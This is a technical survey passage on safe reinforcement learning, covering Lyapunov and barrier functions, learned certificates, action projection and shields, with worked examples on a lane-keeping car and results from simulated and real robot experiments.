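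$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(f(x))<V(x)\ \text{ for every other state }x\text{ in the region}$$

Suppose a controller steers a car back to the centre of its lane, and $x$ is the car's distance from the centre in metres. The controller works less well further out:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12x^3$$

We can take $V(x)=x^2$. From 0.8 metres, the car moves to 0.66, 0.47 and then 0.29 metres, and $V$ falls from 0.64 to 0.43, 0.22 and 0.08. From 1.2 metres the controller fails, and the car drifts out to 1.46 and then 2.30 metres.

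The states with $V(x)\le c$ form a level set. If $V$ falls everywhere in a level set except at the equilibrium, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A car that starts within 0.8 metres of the centre therefore stays within 0.8 metres. The region of attraction contains all states from which the system returns to the equilibrium, here those less than 1 metre from the centre.

For the system to converge, $V$ has to fall, not just stay level. A frictionless pendulum, for example, keeps its energy constant and swings forever. Kushwaha and Biron (2025, revised 2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that if $V$ is only known not to rise, proving convergence usually takes a further argument.

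### The same inequality for two purposes

Suppose $V$ is never negative and falls by at least $w(x_t)\ge0$ at each step. Adding up the steps gives

$$V(x_{t+1})\le V(x_t)-w(x_t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t\ge0}w(x_t)\le V(x_0)$$

To prove stability, an engineer chooses a $w$ that grows with the distance from the equilibrium. The infinite sum is finite, so its terms must shrink to zero and the system must approach the equilibrium. In safe policy iteration, $w$ is the constraint cost, $V$ is the bound on the sum from each state, and the inequality holds in expectation, so the same summation shows that the total expected cost stays within the budget.

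Neither stability nor staying within a cost budget guarantees the other. If there is a pothole between 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane, the car that starts at 0.8 metres hits it on its second step, even though the controller is stable. An agent can also stay within a cost budget without ever returning to a particular state.

### Any learner, but only safe choices

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, base the agent's available actions on a Lyapunov function $L$. An engineer designs several controllers by hand, each of which lowers $L$, and the agent learns only when to switch between them. The agent's safety doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, because even random switching lowers $L$.

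Their first theorem concerns a target set $T$ and a function $L$ that is positive outside it. If every available action either leads into $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$, the system enters $T$ within $L(s_0)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up. Otherwise $L$ would fall to zero or below while the system was still outside $T$, where $L$ must be positive. Suppose the car has two steering programs, and each either brings it within 10 centimetres of the centre or lowers $x^2$ by at least 0.02. From 0.8 metres, the car gets within 10 centimetres in at most 0.64 ÷ 0.02 = 32 steps, whichever programs the agent picks, and never goes further out than 0.8 metres on the way.

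In a random environment, no action may be certain to lower $L$. The second theorem requires that $L$ have an upper limit $U$, that the agent choose a suitable action with probability at least $q$, and that such an action work with probability at least $p$. If $n=U/\Delta$, rounded up, then $n$ successes in a row are enough to reach $T$, so

$$\Pr(\text{target not reached within }mn\text{ steps})\le\big(1-p^nq^n\big)^m$$

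The system therefore eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but the bound on the time it takes can be very weak. With $p=0.9$, $q=0.8$ and $n=5$, the probability of not reaching the target within 100 steps is at most 1.4 per cent. Increasing $n$ to 20 raises this bound to 99 per cent.

Perkins and Barto tested the approach in simulation on four control problems. One was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Swinging it up requires adding energy, so the energy still missing can serve as a Lyapunov function during the swing. They had to cap the pendulum's speed in the simulator, mainly because some agents without the Lyapunov restriction learned to spin it faster and faster. The restricted agents performed reasonably from the start and learned more quickly than the unrestricted ones.

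This approach requires work from the engineer beforehand. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find, and that the restriction may exclude better behaviour. The approach also suits only certain tasks, such as reaching a goal region, staying there or following a path.

### Enlarging a region of attraction with data

The engineer also has to know the dynamics well enough to be sure that each controller lowers $L$. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues start with an imperfect model and one fixed controller, and learn the controller's region of attraction by experimenting on the real system. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues also improve the controller.

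Both methods model the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a confidence interval. The intervals narrow where the agent has collected data. For a state $x$ and action $u$, the 2017 method uses the data so far to compute an upper confidence bound $U_n(x,u)$ on the value of $V$ at the next state. If this bound is below $V(x)$, $V$ decreases for all dynamics within the confidence intervals.

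No computer can check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid. Suppose every state is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. The test at each grid point, as Kushwaha and Biron give it, is

$$U_n(x,u)-V(x)<-L_\Delta\,\tau,\qquad L_\Delta=L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V$$

Here $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy can change between neighbouring states. The margin $L_\Delta\tau$ accounts for the states that the method does not check. If all grid points in a level set pass, $V$ must also decrease at the states between them.

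In the lane example the controller is already part of $f$, so the factor $L_\pi+1$ drops out. Within 0.8 metres of the centre, $V$ has a slope of at most 1.6 and $f$ a slope of at most 1.46, which gives $L_\Delta=1.6\times1.46+1.6=3.94$. If every position is within 1 centimetre of a grid point, $V$ must fall by more than 0.039 at each grid point. Under the true dynamics, it falls by 0.21 at 0.8 metres, well above this threshold. If a model instead predicts a next position of 0.66 metres with an uncertainty of 0.05 metres, $V$ could be as high as 0.50 after the step. That is still a fall of at least 0.14, so the point passes. With an uncertainty of 0.14 metres, $V$ could be as high as 0.63, and the point fails until the agent has more data.

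The test fails near the equilibrium on every grid, because $V$ does not decrease at the equilibrium itself. Even with the true dynamics, $V$ decreases by less than the required 0.039 at grid points less than 24 centimetres from the equilibrium. A finer grid shrinks this region but can't eliminate it. The test therefore proves that the car returns to within 24 centimetres of the centre, and the designer needs another argument to show that it reaches the centre.

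The algorithm begins with a policy that has a small, known region of attraction. It looks for the policy with the largest region that passes the test, then runs experiments that keep the agent inside that region, favouring those that are informative about the dynamics. The new data narrow the confidence intervals, so more grid points pass and the region can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the estimated region lies inside the true region of attraction with high probability. They improved a neural-network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over during learning.

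The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constants and on the statistical assumptions behind the confidence intervals. If the real dynamics change more abruptly than the designer assumed, the intervals can be too narrow and the region too large. Kushwaha and Biron also criticise the need for a safe initial policy and the difficulty of applying Gaussian processes to systems with many state variables. The grid is also difficult to use with many state variables. For the lane, 81 points are enough, but a cart that balances a pole has four state variables, and 81 values for each make a grid of 43 million points.

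### Safe policy iteration with neural networks

Chow and colleagues extended safe policy iteration to large state spaces and unknown dynamics in a different way. They replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. One network learns the reward, another the expected constraint cost $Q_D(s,a)$, and a third the expected number of steps left in the episode, $Q_T(s,a)$. The limits then come from

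$$Q_L(s,a)=Q_D(s,a)+\epsilon\,Q_T(s,a),\qquad\epsilon=\frac{d_0-Q_D(s_0)}{Q_T(s_0)}$$

where the values at $s_0$ are averages over the current policy's actions. This is the constant auxiliary cost of safe policy iteration, with learned estimates in place of exact values.

Safe DQN adapts the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from stored experience. Its only change is to choose the best action by solving the small linear program with the Lyapunov limit. Safe policy improvement instead evaluates the current policy before improving it, as policy iteration does.

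A very large state space has too many states to solve a separate optimisation problem for each one, so both algorithms solve it for a batch of states and train a policy network to imitate the solutions, a step called distillation. Safe policy improvement can also mix the new policy with the old one, so that each update changes the policy less.

Every network adds an error. Suppose the cost network estimates the risk of the risky action as 0.18 instead of 0.2, and the limit in each room is 0.1. The test then allows the risky action with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.18 = 0.56, so the policy fails with probability 0.111, although its estimated failure probability is exactly 0.1. Distillation can raise the failure probability further if the policy network imitates the solutions imperfectly.

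Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on the 25-by-25 grid with unknown dynamics, using budgets of 1 and 5. The agent observed its position in one version and an image of the map in another. All methods started from a randomised policy. Once safe DQN or safe policy improvement had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. Their returns were in some cases close to those of the same algorithms without a constraint. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and was more likely to exceed the budget, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. These results don't cover the time before the first safe policy, when a real robot could already be damaged.

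### Correcting the parameters or the action

Safe DQN needs a list of possible actions, but a robot arm can apply any torque within a range. In 2019, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* introduced two methods for continuous actions. Both replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest one that meets the Lyapunov limit.

Parameter projection corrects the weights of the policy network. The exact problem has a separate constraint for every state, so the method averages the constraints over states the agent recently visited. It also replaces each constraint with a linear approximation around the current weights. With the constant auxiliary cost, this gives the same constraint as CPO. The averaged constraint can hold even when the policy violates the limit in some states, for example if it exceeds the limit by 0.1 in one visited state and is 0.1 below it in another.

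Action projection leaves the weights alone and adds a last layer to the network, which corrects each action. Let $\hat a$ be the proposed action, $a_B$ the baseline's action, and $g$ the gradient of the expected constraint cost with respect to the action at $a_B$. The layer returns the solution of

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\hat a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top(a-a_B)\le\epsilon$$

With a single constraint there is a formula for the solution:

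$$a=\hat a-\lambda g,\qquad\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top(\hat a-a_B)-\epsilon}{g^\top g}\Big)$$

Suppose the baseline drives a robot at 1 metre per second and the network outputs 2. At the baseline speed, each extra metre per second adds 0.2 to the expected cost. The auxiliary cost is $(1-\gamma)$ times the unused budget, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and an unused budget of 5, it is 0.05. Then $\lambda=(0.2-0.05)/0.04=3.75$, and the layer lowers the speed to 2 − 3.75 × 0.2 = 1.25 metres per second.

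This action meets the linear constraint exactly, but may not meet the real one. If the expected cost is 0.1 times the square of the speed, its slope at 1 metre per second is 0.2, but raising the speed to 1.25 metres per second increases the cost by 0.056, which is 12.5 per cent more than the limit allows. Because of errors like this and those of the networks, the 2019 paper claims only *near*-satisfaction of the constraint at each update.

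The paper suggests two remedies. If a policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm can recover as CPO does, by reducing only the constraint cost for a while. It can also aim for a lower budget, $d_0(1-\delta)$. In the two rooms with the faulty cost network, aiming for 0.09 would make the real failure probability 0.1. But choosing the right $\delta$ requires knowing how wrong the network is.

### Tests on simulated and real robots

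The 2019 experiments combined both projections with two policy-gradient algorithms. One of them, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), can reuse old data, while the other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns from fresh data. There were four simulated tasks:

| Task | Constraint cost | Longest episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 1 for each step above a speed of 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
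| Point robot on a circle | 1 for each step outside a strip | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point robot collecting apples | 1 for each bomb | 15 steps | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Four-legged robot collecting apples | 1 for each bomb | 500 steps | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

Some of these budgets are generous. The runner may break its speed limit in a quarter of steps. The four-legged robot's map starts with eight bombs, so the robot could exceed its DDPG budget of 10 only if a bomb can count more than once.

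Over ten training runs per method, both projections soon brought the constraint cost below the budget, while the Lagrangian method's constraint cost hovered around it. The Lagrangian method earned far more reward than the projections on the circle task with DDPG, but exceeded the budget more often. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO, but PPO controlled the constraint cost better.

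For the comparison with CPO, the experiments used the paper's own PPO version of parameter projection instead of the original algorithm. This version leaves out the line search that CPO uses to check a proposed step and shorten it if necessary, so the original might have had fewer violations.

In a harder test, a simulated robot used a laser scanner to navigate to goals 5 to 10 metres away in an office building. The constraint cost measured the robot's speed during collisions, so the robot could touch a wall slowly but not hit it at speed. Both projections reached the goal more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian methods. However, every method ended training above the cost limit, and the paper attributes this to network errors, randomness and a limit that was too strict.

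This is hard to reconcile with Kushwaha and Biron's statement that projection methods of this kind can enforce hard safety while the agent acts. Even in theory, the 2019 projections limit only an expected cost, and in this test the cost exceeded that limit.

The action-projection policy then drove a real Fetch robot through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. The robot completed five rounds of 12 tasks, about 500 metres in total, without hitting furniture or people. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle. This is a good result for a policy trained in simulation, but 60 runs without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate of up to about 5 per cent.

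### Barrier functions

Returning to an equilibrium is more than many safety problems require. A delivery robot may go wherever it likes as long as it stays out of certain areas. Control engineers use barrier functions for this. With the hard constraint written as $h(x)\le0$, the discrete-time condition that Kushwaha and Biron give is

$$h(x_{t+1})\le(1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le1$$

In a safe state $h$ is negative or zero, so the right-hand side is too, and the next state is also safe. A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, but $h$ may rise inside the safe set as long as it doesn't rise too fast.

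Suppose the car must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of the lane, so $h(x)=x^2-0.81$. At 0.2 metres from the centre, $h=-0.77$. With $\eta=0.5$, the next value may be as high as −0.385, which lets the car move out to 0.65 metres in one step. From there it may move to 0.79 metres, and each further step can use up at most half of the remaining margin. A Lyapunov condition on $x^2$ would forbid any movement away from the centre. With $\eta=1$ the car may go straight to the edge, and with $\eta=0$ it may not move outwards at all.

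Many authors define the safe set by $h\ge0$ instead, which reverses the inequalities. Kushwaha and Biron define it by $h\le0$ but write one example with the opposite sign.

If an agent chooses the actions, $h$ is a control barrier function only if some action meets the condition in every safe state. The obvious choice of $h$ can fail this test. For the car that brakes in front of a wall, $h=-x$ fails because the car may already be too close to stop. The function

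$$h(x,v)=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}-x$$

compares the stopping distance with the distance to the wall. Full braking leaves its value unchanged, so the condition can always hold where $h\le0$. These are exactly the states in the maximum feasible region. A control barrier function therefore has to describe a set of states that the agent can keep safe, which feasible policy iteration and reachability methods compute.

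Given a valid barrier function, a filter can replace the learner's action with the closest action that meets the barrier function's condition. If the action enters the condition linearly, finding the closest action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at each step. Kushwaha and Biron describe a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that adds such a correction to the learner's action. In a second version, the controller also keeps the corrections from earlier rounds, which guides exploration and speeds up learning.

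When there are several constraints or the model is inaccurate, there may be no action that satisfies every constraint. Designers often add a slack variable, which permits violations at a high penalty, so that the program always has a solution. The action the filter returns may then be unsafe.

### Learning a certificate

A Lyapunov or barrier function that proves a property of a system is a certificate. Finding one by hand is difficult for a complicated robot, so researchers train neural networks to find them. Kushwaha and Biron describe how Chang and colleagues did this in 2021, by minimising a loss over $N$ sampled states:

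$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\max\big(0,-V(x_i)\big)+\max\big(0,\dot V(x_i)\big)\Big]+V(0)^2$$

The loss terms penalise negative values of the Lyapunov function $V$, increases over time, and nonzero values at the equilibrium. Without a model, the algorithm estimates the rate of change $\dot V$ from the difference between two successive states.

A loss of zero does not prove stability, because the function that is zero everywhere also achieves it. Training must therefore force $V$ to be positive away from the equilibrium. The estimate of $\dot V$ can also be wrong. For example, when the car moves from 5 to 2.5 centimetres from the centre, a measurement error of 3 centimetres can make it appear to move outwards.

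Even a good Lyapunov function may satisfy the required conditions only where there are training data. A certificate that looks valid on the states the current policy visits may fail elsewhere, for example when the next policy update leads the agent to new states. Kushwaha and Biron list this among the main open problems.

Fresh random samples can show how common violations are. If a learned function passes at all 1,000 newly sampled states, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at no more than about 0.3 per cent of states drawn from the same distribution. But if each step had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of taking the agent to a state where the function fails, the agent would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one such state within 1,000 steps. A learned but unverified certificate supports only this kind of statistical claim. It can still serve as a training signal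 that steers the agent away from danger.

### Checking every state

Verification has to cover all states, including those without data. The grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues does this with Lipschitz constants. If the functions are polynomials, algebra can be more precise. For the car in its lane,

$$V(x)-V(f(x))=\tfrac14\,x^2\,(1-x^2)\,(3+x^2)$$

The right-hand side is positive for every distance between 0 and 1 metre, so $V$ falls throughout the region of attraction, including the last 24 centimetres, where the grid test failed. Sum-of-squares programming automates such proofs by searching for a way to write an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Kushwaha and Biron list a method that uses this technique to construct barrier functions for reinforcement learning.

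For neural networks, a verifier can search for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. An exhaustive search that finds no violation proves the certificate for the region searched. These searches become slow as networks and state spaces grow, and a new policy generally needs a new proof.

Verification also needs a model of the dynamics, or at least reliable bounds on them. Kushwaha and Biron find that research has moved decisively towards model-free methods since 2017, which makes learning easier to apply but means that a certificate can only be checked against samples. A proof about a simulator may not hold for the real machine. The Fetch robot wobbled in the office but not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

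## Shields that forbid every action that could lead to failure

A shield checks the agent's actions instead of its policy, so it doesn't need a new proof whenever the policy changes. As with Perkins and Barto's hand-designed controllers, the safety guarantee holds for any learning algorithm.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. An algorithm computes the shield before training starts, using a safety rule and a coarse model of what can happen in the environment.

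### A rule and a model

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Its operator $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". Suppose a robot moves along a grid of four cells in a row. Cells 1 and 2 are cool, cells 3 and 4 are hot, and the robot must never spend three steps in a row on hot cells:

$$G\,\neg\big(\text{hot}\wedge X\,\text{hot}\wedge XX\,\text{hot}\big)$$

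The method covers only safety rules, whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety rule, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still get there.

A standard procedure turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one by one and tracks whatever the rule depends on. Here it only has to count the robot's consecutive steps on hot cells. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 are allowed, and 3 is a violation.

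The model lists the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. It must include every result that can occur in the real environment, and it may include others. In the example, the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if it runs into a wall. In cell 3 its wheels may spin, which leaves it there for another step.

### A game against the worst outcome

The next step combines the model with the automaton, so that a state consists of the robot's cell and its count. The algorithm treats the result as a game in which the robot picks the actions and an opponent picks the outcomes. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule. To find the states from which it can always win, the algorithm starts with all states that don't yet violate the rule and keeps removing those with no safe action:

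$$W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\ \text{some action has all its possible next states in }W_i\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are in $W$. If the robot starts on a cool cell, the game has five states without a violation:

| Cell, count | Possible results of moving left | Possible results of moving right | Removed |
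|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | never |
| 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | never |
| 3, 1 | 2, 0 or 3, 2 | 4, 2 or 3, 2 | in round 2 |
| 3, 2 | 2, 0 or violation | violation | in round 1 |
| 4, 2 | violation | violation | in round 1 |

The shield therefore stops the robot from moving right in cell 2. If the wheels could not spin, the robot could always return from cell 3 in time. The shield would then let it enter cell 3 but not cell 4.

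This calculation is a form of dynamic programming, and the winning region plays the same role as the maximum feasible region in feasible policy iteration. Here, however, an action may have several outcomes, and all of them must be safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton for the valve has six states and the model has 100 water levels. With one extra state for a violation and one for behaviour outside the model, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening above a level of 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

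### Why it can guarantee both safety and minimal interference

The shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, provided that the agent starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the model allows. This holds because every state in the region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the agent in the region.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation within a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and gives every outcome the model allows a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

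The guarantee of minimal interference is relative to the model. If the robot's wheels never spin, the shield keeps it out of cell 3 unnecessarily. A designer who believes this can remove the spinning from the model, but if the wheels do spin, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

A shield can guarantee both safety and minimal interference under a hard constraint because the constraint applies to each possible run separately. Whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state, not on what the agent would have done elsewhere. In the two-room example with a budget of 0.1, by contrast, the risk permitted in room B depends on the policy in room A. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that allows some probability of failure cannot always guarantee both properties.

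Forbidding all risk can reduce the reward an agent earns. In the two rooms, a classical shield blocks both risky actions, so the agent earns 0 instead of 3. The shield would block them even if they failed only once in a million attempts. In the corridor, a robot that enters cell 3 and immediately turns back breaks the rule only if its wheels spin twice in a row. If they spin 1 per cent of the time, the probability of this is 0.0001, but the shield still blocks the move.

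Sometimes no such shield exists. On Chow and colleagues' grid, a series of random moves can carry the agent to an obstacle from any cell except the goal, where the episode ends, whatever actions it chooses. Only the goal is therefore in the winning region.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the agent learns in an ordinary MDP with some actions removed. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It also works with a policy that can't be retrained, and the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. According to *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from Utrecht University, post-posed shields can also be easier to combine with some deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

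Preemptive and post-posed shields can be converted into each other. Heck and colleagues obtain a preemptive shield by listing all the choices that a post-posed shield would leave unchanged. Converting a preemptive shield into a post-posed one also requires a rule for replacing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed safe action, or let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

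### What the learner records

Suppose the agent proposes the risky action in room B, and a post-posed shield replaces it with the safe one, which earns a reward of 0. The learner records this 0 for the safe action, because that was the action taken. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the risky action.

When the shield blocks a risky action, one option is to record a punishment for it, for example −1, so that the agent learns to avoid the action without ever having failed. The other is to record the same reward of 0 as for the safe action. The agent then has no reason to prefer the safe action, and its final policy may keep proposing the risky one. The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. This is a problem if the shield depends on something available only during training,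 such as planning that requires a lot of computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) raises this problem about several earlier methods.

A learning algorithm can keep its convergence guarantee when a shield is added, under two conditions. The environment and the shield together form a new MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. First, if the shield picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must stay fixed, or the new MDP would keep changing. Second, the learner must observe the shield's state. If the robot in the corridor observed only its cell and not its count, a move out of cell 3 could be harmless one time and a violation the next, even though the robot had the same observation both times. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner doesn't need the shield's state if the rule concerns only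 single moments, such as "never touch a wall", and the current observation determines the state of the model.

The learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits, so an overcautious shield permanently lowers the learner's reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available. In simulated Safety Gymnasium tasks, agents with a filter had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without one.

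### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in small simulated environments. In two grid worlds, of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or, in the larger grid, a moving opponent. Computing each shield took 2 seconds or less. Only agents without a shield received negative rewards, and shielded agents tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions worked less well than a shield, because the penalized agent never reached the best reward.

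On the larger grid, the agent found the optimal path only when it submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for blocked ones. Otherwise, it took a longer path. So how a shield handles blocked actions can affect the reward even when every version of the shield is safe.

In another test, a deep Q-network learned to drive a car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it can turn parallel to a wall within about 25 pixels. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The water-tank controllers found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

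In *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations of the rules and made no difference to the score. But it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A shield for a real machine would need sensors that reliably provide such information.

For the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced *Seaquest* with a maze based on *Pac-Man*. The shield took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the agent cleared the maze from the first episode. The researchers wrote the models for all these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that needing such a model is the method's main drawback.

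### When many proposals become one action

In a continuous action space, a shield often replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1.2 and 3 metres per second both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 1.2 was much closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

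Its effect depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the correction as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm works out how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the example, the executed speed is $\Phi(u)=\min(u,1)$, so

$$\frac{d\Phi}{du}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }u<1\\0&\text{if }u>1\end{cases}$$

Suppose the best speed is 0.5 but the policy proposes 3. A slightly lower proposal would still result in a speed of 1, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning can remain stuck like this indefinitely. With several action variables, the policy loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, unless the proposal projects onto a corner.

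If the correction is part of the environment, the algorithm instead learns a value for each proposal. The true value is the same for all speeds above 1, but a neural network only approximates it, so its estimate may still have a slope that changes the policy. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does less harm in this arrangement. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, both arrangements have the same optimal value, so the problem is in learning a good policy rather than in how good the best policy can be.

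A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. At 0.5 per metre per second, a proposal of 3 is penalised by 1 and a proposal of 1.2 by 0.1, which encourages proposals closer to the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, building the correction into the policy can match or outperform leaving it in the environment. Rao and colleagues also object that a filter intervenes only near the boundary, so the machine's movements become jerky if the policy keeps pushing outwards.

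### Checking only the next state

Solving the game in advance requires going through every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a robot has to work in unfamiliar buildings, the state must also include the positions of the obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids going through every state by checking only the one that the robot is about to enter.

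The method needs a backup policy and a set of states in which this policy is guaranteed to stay safe forever. For a car, the backup policy can be to brake, and the safe states are those in which the car is stationary. A state is recoverable if the backup policy reaches one of these safe states from it within a fixed number of steps and without a violation. At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's action, then the backup policy from the resulting state. If that state is recoverable, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy for that step.

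Suppose the car from the braking example is 6 metres from the wall at speed 3, and its learned policy never brakes. Keeping its speed would take it to distance 3, where full braking would stop it exactly at the wall, so the shield allows the action. At distance 3, keeping its speed would take it to the wall at speed 3, so the shield brakes. The car moves 3, 2 and 1 metres. Feasible policy iteration took three rounds to find the same approach.

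The car starts in a recoverable state, and the shield blocks any action that would take it to an unrecoverable one. The backup policy also leads from each recoverable state to another, so the car stays safe forever. The computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the simulation. If the simulation is too short or runs out of time, the shield treats the state as unrecoverable, which can reduce reward but doesn't make the car less safe.

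The backup policy may be learned with reinforcement learning. If it is poor, fewer states are recoverable and the shield intervenes more often, but the car remains safe because the simulation reveals any failure. Robots that balance are harder to protect. The slightest push topples a pole standing upright on a cart, so Bastani adds a feedback controller and calculates a region in which it keeps the pole up. The proof for this region requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani uses an approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

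### Planning a better recovery

A backup policy that only brakes can keep a robot from doing its task. If the learned policy repeatedly heads for an obstacle, the shield stops the robot each time, even though the robot could safely drive around the obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss as recovery regret. In each state where the shield intervenes, recovery regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return from taking the backup action once and then acting optimally.

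To reduce it, their shield looks for a better safe action when it has to intervene. A planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n\,Q(s_n,a_n)$$

while visiting only states from which the original backup policy can still recover. The learned value $Q$ estimates the reward beyond the planning horizon of $n$ steps. The robot takes the first action of the plan, and the process starts again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the shield uses the backup policy. An inaccurate $Q$ can therefore lead to a bad detour but not to a collision.

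The learner records a large penalty for the action it proposed and the actual reward for the action the robot took. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the same punishment option, but here the executed action is worth imitating.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the regret is at most proportional to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the horizon. The bound shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, but slowly if $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the five-step horizon of their experiments, $\gamma^n$ is 0.95.

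They compared the two kinds of model-predictive shielding on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Neither had to intervene in the five tasks with static environments. In the other eight, the robot had to get past moving obstacles or through openings in rotating walls. It either controlled its acceleration directly or steered with two wheels.

| Task | Control | Interventions per episode, original | Dynamic | Return, original | Dynamic |
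|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate | acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates | acceleration | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick gates | acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate | two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two gates | two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
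| Two thick gates | two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The dynamic version intervened 76 per cent less often overall. It increased return greatly where the original shield kept the robot from making progress, but negligibly where a single gate posed little difficulty. In many runs, the original shield intervened more often as training went on, because the learned policy headed more directly for the goal and kept running into the same obstacle.

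CPO, a Lagrangian method and an algorithm that penalizes unsafe steps earned no positive return on any of the eight moving tasks. They learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. Results were more mixed on the static tasks. On one of them, CPO earned 33.0 and the Lagrangian method 34.1, compared with 20.2 for dynamic shielding, but CPO and the Lagrangian method violated the constraint.

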